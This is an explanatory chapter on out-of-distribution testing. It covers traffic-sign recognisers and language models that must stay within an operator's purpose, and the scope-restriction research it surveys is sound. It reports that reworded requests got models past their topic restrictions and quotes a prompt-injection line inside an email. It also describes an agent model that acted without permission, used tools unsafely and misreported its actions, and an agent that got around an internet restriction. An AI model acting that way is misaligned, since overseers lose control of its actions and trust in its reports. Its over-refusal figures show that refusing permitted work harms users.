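A metamorphic test checks how a model's output changes when the tester alters the input in a known way. If F is the model, g is the change to the input and h is the change required in the output, the model should satisfy F(g(x)) = h(F(x)). This equation covers the invariance and equivariance requirements from the previous section. Testers can check monotonicity requirements by comparing the model's outputs for a lower and a higher input.

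These tests don't require anyone to know the correct answer, so developers can run them on large numbers of unlabelled pictures from vehicles in use. Suppose they add light snow to 100,000 pictures of signs and the model's answer changes for 1,200 of them. If the snow leaves every sign readable, at least one of the model's two answers is wrong for each of those 1,200 pictures. The model has therefore made at least 1,200 errors in 200,000 answers, or 0.6%.

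The true error rate could be much higher, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. A network that calls a dog a truck will probably still do so after the picture shifts by one pixel. The alteration must also leave the correct answer unchanged, or change it in the stated way. If added snow makes an 80 look like a 30, the test would count a reasonable answer as an error.

Metamorphic tests check the same kinds of requirement as formal verification, but only on the inputs that testers run. However, they work with models of any size and with changes, such as snow, that are hard to express mathematically.

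### What a pass shows

Suppose the developers of a German traffic-sign recogniser require it to output "unknown sign" for at least 90% of pictures of sign types it wasn't trained on. They have pictures of 43 types. For an extrapolation test, they set aside every picture of the roundabout sign, then use only the other 42 types to retrain the recogniser and set its threshold for outputting "unknown sign". They then test it on 400 pictures of roundabout signs, and it outputs "unknown sign" for 372 of them, or 93%.

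The approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.93 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400) = 0.93 ± 0.025

or 90.5% to 95.5%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the recogniser passes. But the calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. If they show only 40 physical signs, with ten very similar pictures of each, the test may contain little more information than 40 independent pictures would. The margin would then be about 8 percentage points, and the result would no longer establish that the recogniser meets the requirement.

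Even with 400 independent pictures, the interval applies only to roundabout signs photographed under similar conditions. The test is useful evidence that the recogniser can reject a type of sign it hasn't trained on, but it doesn't give an error rate for other types. A roundabout sign is blue with three white arrows, so it looks quite different from most other signs. If the developers left the 60 km/h sign out of training instead, the recogniser might well read it as 50 or 80, because those signs have the same shape, colours and final digit.

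The developers could repeat the test with ten other types of sign, chosen at random. Even if the recogniser passed every time, it might still fail on roughly a quarter of all types, because a recogniser that could pass for only 74% of them would have about a 5% chance of passing all ten. Passing for all 43 would reduce this possible failure rate to about 7%, but only if future signs were a random sample from the same population as the existing ones. They aren't, because governments design new signs for new purposes and often make them look like existing ones.

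Each test also uses a different retrained model, while the recogniser in the car has trained on all 43 types. The tests therefore evaluate the developers' method of building recognisers more directly than the recogniser they will sell. This matters because versions of the same network can differ considerably in how well they detect OOD inputs. If developers start with a model that someone else trained on pictures from the internet, those pictures may have included roundabout signs, in which case removing the signs from the new training data doesn't make them unfamiliar to the model.

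A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because failing on one type of sign is enough to show that the method doesn't work for every unknown sign. The developers can then improve the detector, but the type of sign they used to do so can no longer test how it handles something new. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore ask developers to document any changes they make after a poor result. If the recogniser keeps misreading unfamiliar speed limits, the developers could also change how the car uses its output. For example, the car could speed up in response to a sign only if the map shows the same limit, which would help even when the recogniser is confident and wrong.

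## Language models that accept almost any input

The developers of a traffic-sign recogniser can state fairly precisely which pictures it should receive. A large language model accepts any text, and companies sell the same model for programming, translation, tutoring and much else. Its target population is therefore everything that people may ask it. Almost no request falls outside this population, but no test set is a representative sample of it, because nobody knows before launch what users will ask, and the mix of requests changes as users find new uses.

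### Three meanings of "outside"

A request to a language model can be out of distribution in three senses. It can be unlike the model's training text, unlike the requests used to evaluate the model, or outside the purpose of the operator, the company that builds a product on the model.

Suppose an insurer uses a general-purpose model for a chatbot that explains its health policies. The insurer tests the chatbot on 2,000 English questions from customers.

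| Request | Unlike the training data? | Unlike the insurer's tests? | Outside the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a policy covers physiotherapy | Probably not | No | No |
| The same question in Hindi | Probably not | Yes | No |
| A question about terms issued last week | Yes | Probably | No |
| A request for a Python program | No | Yes | Yes |

The model has probably seen a vast amount of Python code, and its maker has probably tested it on programming, but the insurer still wants the chatbot to refuse the Python request. The insurer does want an answer about last week's terms, but the training data can't contain them, so the insurer has to supply the document.

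Many developers don't disclose their training data, but they may announce its cutoff date. A question about later events is certainly outside the data. The operator's purpose is much easier to define, because the operator chooses it. Researchers who study the limits of that purpose often call requests outside it "out-of-domain", which they abbreviate to OOD, the same abbreviation used for "out-of-distribution".

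### Telling the model what to refuse

The easiest way to limit which requests a deployed model answers is a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's request. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should answer and what it must refuse, with examples of both.

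The off-topic requests were 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions. Lei and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each question so that it looked relevant to the assistant but still asked for the same information. For example, a rewrite might present a physics question as part of a staff quiz. The table gives English results for six of the 26 models they tested.

| Model | Suitable requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
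|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

Instructions alone worked well with two of these models and badly with others. A model with a high score can still fail, as Lei and colleagues showed when they got leading commercial models to answer a programming question by disguising it further.

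Answering one off-topic question also made a model more likely to answer others. Llama-3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, refused 99.6% of undisguised off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one.

Lei and colleagues then added a sentence after each request telling the model to focus on its system prompt. With this reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of suitable ones. But Gemma-3 (27B) accepted only 37.1% of suitable questions with the reminder, down from 73.7% without it. An operator therefore has to test such a reminder on the model it uses.

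### Screening requests with a classifier

A separate classifier can check each request before the main model answers. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes such a filter for the help desk of a protein structure database. The filter accepts greetings and questions about depositing structures, data formats and related methods, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. If a question passes the filter but the documentation doesn't answer it, the help desk tells the user so and directs them to other resources or a person.

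In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built a classifier that estimates the probability that a user's request is irrelevant to an assistant's system prompt. The classifier receives both the request and the prompt, so an operator can use it for a new assistant without retraining it.

Operators rarely have real requests before launch, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, half on-topic and half off-topic. They trained two small models on pairs from this collection. One, a cross-encoder, reads the system prompt and the request as a single text. The other, a bi-encoder, converts each into numbers separately and then compares them.

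On 17,201 pairs kept out of training, about 99% of the requests each model rejected were off topic. Chua and colleagues then took harmful requests from other collections and paired them with randomly chosen system prompts for specialised assistants. The table gives the share of off-topic or harmful requests each model caught.

| Test data | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs written by GPT-4o | 99% | 95% |
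| JailbreakBench (attempts to get around a model's safety training) | 68% | 82% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM (harmful requests) | 78% | 97% |
| Locally specific harmful requests | 74% | 86% |

The cross-encoder did better on the held-out pairs but worse on all four kinds of request that neither model was trained on. A developer who chose between them using only the held-out pairs would have picked the worse one for these requests. Shafaei and colleagues found the same problem with image detectors.

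JailbreakBench also contains harmless requests, and Chua and colleagues counted a classifier's rejection of any of these as a false alarm. By that count, 24% of the cross-encoder's rejections and 16% of the bi-encoder's were wrong. But a harmless request paired with a random specialised assistant is often off topic too, so some of these rejections were probably correct.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of rejections in use, where off-topic requests are rarer. If 2% of real requests were off-topic, about a third of the cross-encoder's rejections would be wrong, even if its error rates were the same as on the held-out pairs. Chua and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold and retraining on real requests once they arrive. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where two of the three researchers work, has used the off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024.

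Developers can also do without off-topic examples. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses only suitable requests to learn the boundary, and warns that wrong rejections may affect some topics or groups of users more than others. *Fence* (2026) describes small models that check both the user's request and the main model's output. Checking the output could help with disguised requests, because the answer to a physics question is still about physics however the user asks it.

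### Training a model to refuse other tasks

Developers can also change the model itself. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) uses public collections of language tasks to compare ways of doing this.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, was meant to accept six types of task, including summarising texts, writing stories and judging whether a review is positive. The training data also contained two types to refuse, mathematical word problems and working out the result of a described function. The main tests of whether the model had learned the boundary used question answering and general requests, such as asking for a recipe, which it was also meant to refuse but had not seen in training.

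| Method | Permitted types refused | Trained rejections refused | Unseen types refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning trained the model to answer permitted requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. The fine-tuned model did well on the types in the training data but refused only 28% of unseen types, fewer than it did with the system prompt alone. It probably learned to recognise mathematics and functions rather than to refuse everything outside the six permitted types. An image classifier with an extra class for "none of these" has the same weakness.

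When Yunis and colleagues reversed the permitted and rejected tasks, the training data contained six types of request to refuse instead of two. Fine-tuning then produced refusals for 99% of requests of the trained types and 52% of requests of unseen types. Fine-tuning also improved considerably in other experiments as they added more kinds of rejected request.

Circuit breakers change the model's internal values for rejected requests. If r(x) stands for these values before training and r′(x) for the values afterwards, training tries to make the following number small:

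loss = α · ‖r′(x_a) − r(x_a)‖² + β · max(0, cos(r(x_r), r′(x_r)))

Here x_a is a permitted request, x_r is a rejected one, and the weights α and β change during training. The first term penalises any change to the values for permitted requests. The cosine in the second term is 1 when the old and new values point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the values for rejected requests away from their original direction, which disrupts the model's ability to answer. In the reversed experiment this method refused 96% of unseen types but also 16% of permitted ones. Yunis and colleagues found it hard to tune.

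The probe is a small classifier that monitors a model's internal values without changing the model. It was good at refusing unseen types in both experiments, but it wrongly refused 19% of permitted requests in the first and 4% in the second. All these rates are averages over a few types of task and varied considerably between them. They also come from a small model, so a developer using a much larger one would need to repeat the tests.

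### Rules and judgement for unforeseen requests

The maker of a general-purpose model can't specify its behaviour by telling it to refuse everything outside one topic. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

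The Model Spec relies heavily on a ranking of who may instruct the model. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes that version as a five-level chain of command built on rules. If the insurer restricts its chatbot to health policies and a customer asks for a poem, the insurer's instruction takes priority, even if nobody at OpenAI or the insurer anticipated such a request.

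Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. Anthropic now explains its reasons as well, because it wants Claude to apply broad principles to situations that nobody foresaw. In the current constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. But it argues that rules often fail to cover a situation, and that following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. It still favours rules when errors would be very serious, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

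The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's view that many parts of Claude's constitution state broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though he also points to its hard constraints, ranked priorities and worked examples. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, for instance on medical advice. It wants Claude to put these guidelines ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but they must never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

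A ranking settles conflicts only when the model can identify who gave each instruction. Suppose the insurer's chatbot reads a customer's email containing "approve this claim immediately". The model has to decide whether this is an instruction from the customer or part of a document. If nobody has given a relevant instruction, a ranking alone doesn't determine what the model should do, and it has to infer what the operator would want. So even a system of rules requires some judgement, particularly for requests that nobody foresaw.

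Rules are easier to test than judgement. A developer can check "never reveal another customer's records" by trying many ways of asking for them and counting the breaches. To test a model's judgement, people first have to agree on what good judgement would be in each case. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback of relying on judgement, but a rule that is easy to check is of little use for a request it doesn't cover. Developers can reasonably use rules for the few outcomes that must never occur and leave more of the rest to judgement.

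### Measuring whether a model abstains

One behaviour that developers can specify for unforeseen requests is abstention when no definite answer is possible. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They cover six situations:

- The answer is unknown, as with the date of the next large earthquake in Tokyo.
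- The question has a false premise, such as asking when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize.
- The model's information may be out of date.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary fact. For example, a mathematics problem asks how many apples are left but omits how many there were.
- The user's intention is unclear, as when someone asks for "the best one" without saying of what.

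Responses counted as abstentions if they refused to answer, asked for the missing fact, pointed out the false premise or answered only part of the question. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to classify the responses, and it agreed with people on 88% of a sample. It made enough mistakes that small differences between the tested models mean little.

The tested models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. The share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained ranged from nearly all in one dataset to nearly none in a dataset of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. The Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average.

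Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the models they were built from. Reasoning training improved accuracy on answerable problems but reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact. Sometimes their working expressed uncertainty, but they still gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and it abstained less well on one dataset.

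A likely cause is that training rewards only correct answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards bias models towards definite answers. In a separate series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention also got worse after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

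The evidence on reasoning comes from only two pairs of models, and later results are mixed. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning. On undisguised off-topic questions, the average refusal rate was 50% with reasoning and 70% without, though two of the seven sizes did better with reasoning. On disguised questions, the average was 23% with reasoning and 17% without. The model could answer both kinds of question but should refuse them because of the operator's purpose, so they test a different behaviour from AbstentionBench.

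*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal values indicate whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often don't reflect this. If so, a monitor that reads these values might catch some answers the model should have withheld. Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing the six situations in the system prompt also increased abstention, with little increase in unnecessary abstention.

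The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seem to be no comparable published results for 2026 models. Its scores therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for models now on sale. Developers can change whether a model abstains by including unanswerable questions in training and rewarding abstention on them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authorisation

Some language models now work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An ordinary task can lead an agent to an obstacle nobody foresaw, such as a file it has no permission to open. Developers therefore need to specify which actions the agent may take without asking.

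In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also cited how the model reported its work to users.

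Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes tests in which the model continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when it was unsafe to do so, or did not accurately disclose its actions. That month, OpenAI had also found that an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, but said this was a different model.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles remains difficult. An agent that asks permission at every step would rarely exceed its authority but would save its user little work.

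In this case a developer specified how a model should behave, tested it before release and withheld it because it did not comply. Breaches in OpenAI's own tests were enough to show a problem, so it didn't need a representative sample of future tasks. But none of the three reports gives the number of tests or the rate of failure, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Rai also reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. If so, a developer can't assume that a new version will comply just because the previous one did.

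### Whether broad training makes the boundary obsolete

Arguably, "out-of-distribution" is no longer a useful idea for language models. A model trained on a large share of all public text has seen something similar to most requests, and new requests often combine familiar parts. The model also isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can describe something unfamiliar or say that it doesn't recognise it. Chua and colleagues make the related point that "off-topic" loses much of its meaning if an assistant is told to chat about anything.

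The opposing view is that the boundary still exists but is harder to see, because users can't easily tell from a fluent answer that a question lies outside what anybody has tested. Disguised requests seem to support this view, since Llama-3.3 refused most off-topic questions until they were reworded. However, a defender of broad training could fairly reply that the words were familiar to the model and it simply failed to follow its instructions.

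Differences between languages are harder to dismiss. Mistral (24B) accepted 73% of suitable questions in English but only 49% of the corresponding questions in Hindi. Nobody had disguised these questions, and an operator who tested the assistant only in English would have missed the problem. The model had presumably trained on some Hindi, so the questions may not be outside its training distribution, but the English test results clearly don't apply to them.

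Broad training weakens the case for rejecting a request merely because it is unlike the training data, especially when nobody can check whether it is. But broad training doesn't make a test result valid for requests unlike those tested. The insurer can't find out whether its customers' questions resemble the model's training data, but it can compare them with its own 2,000 test questions and see that none were in Hindi.
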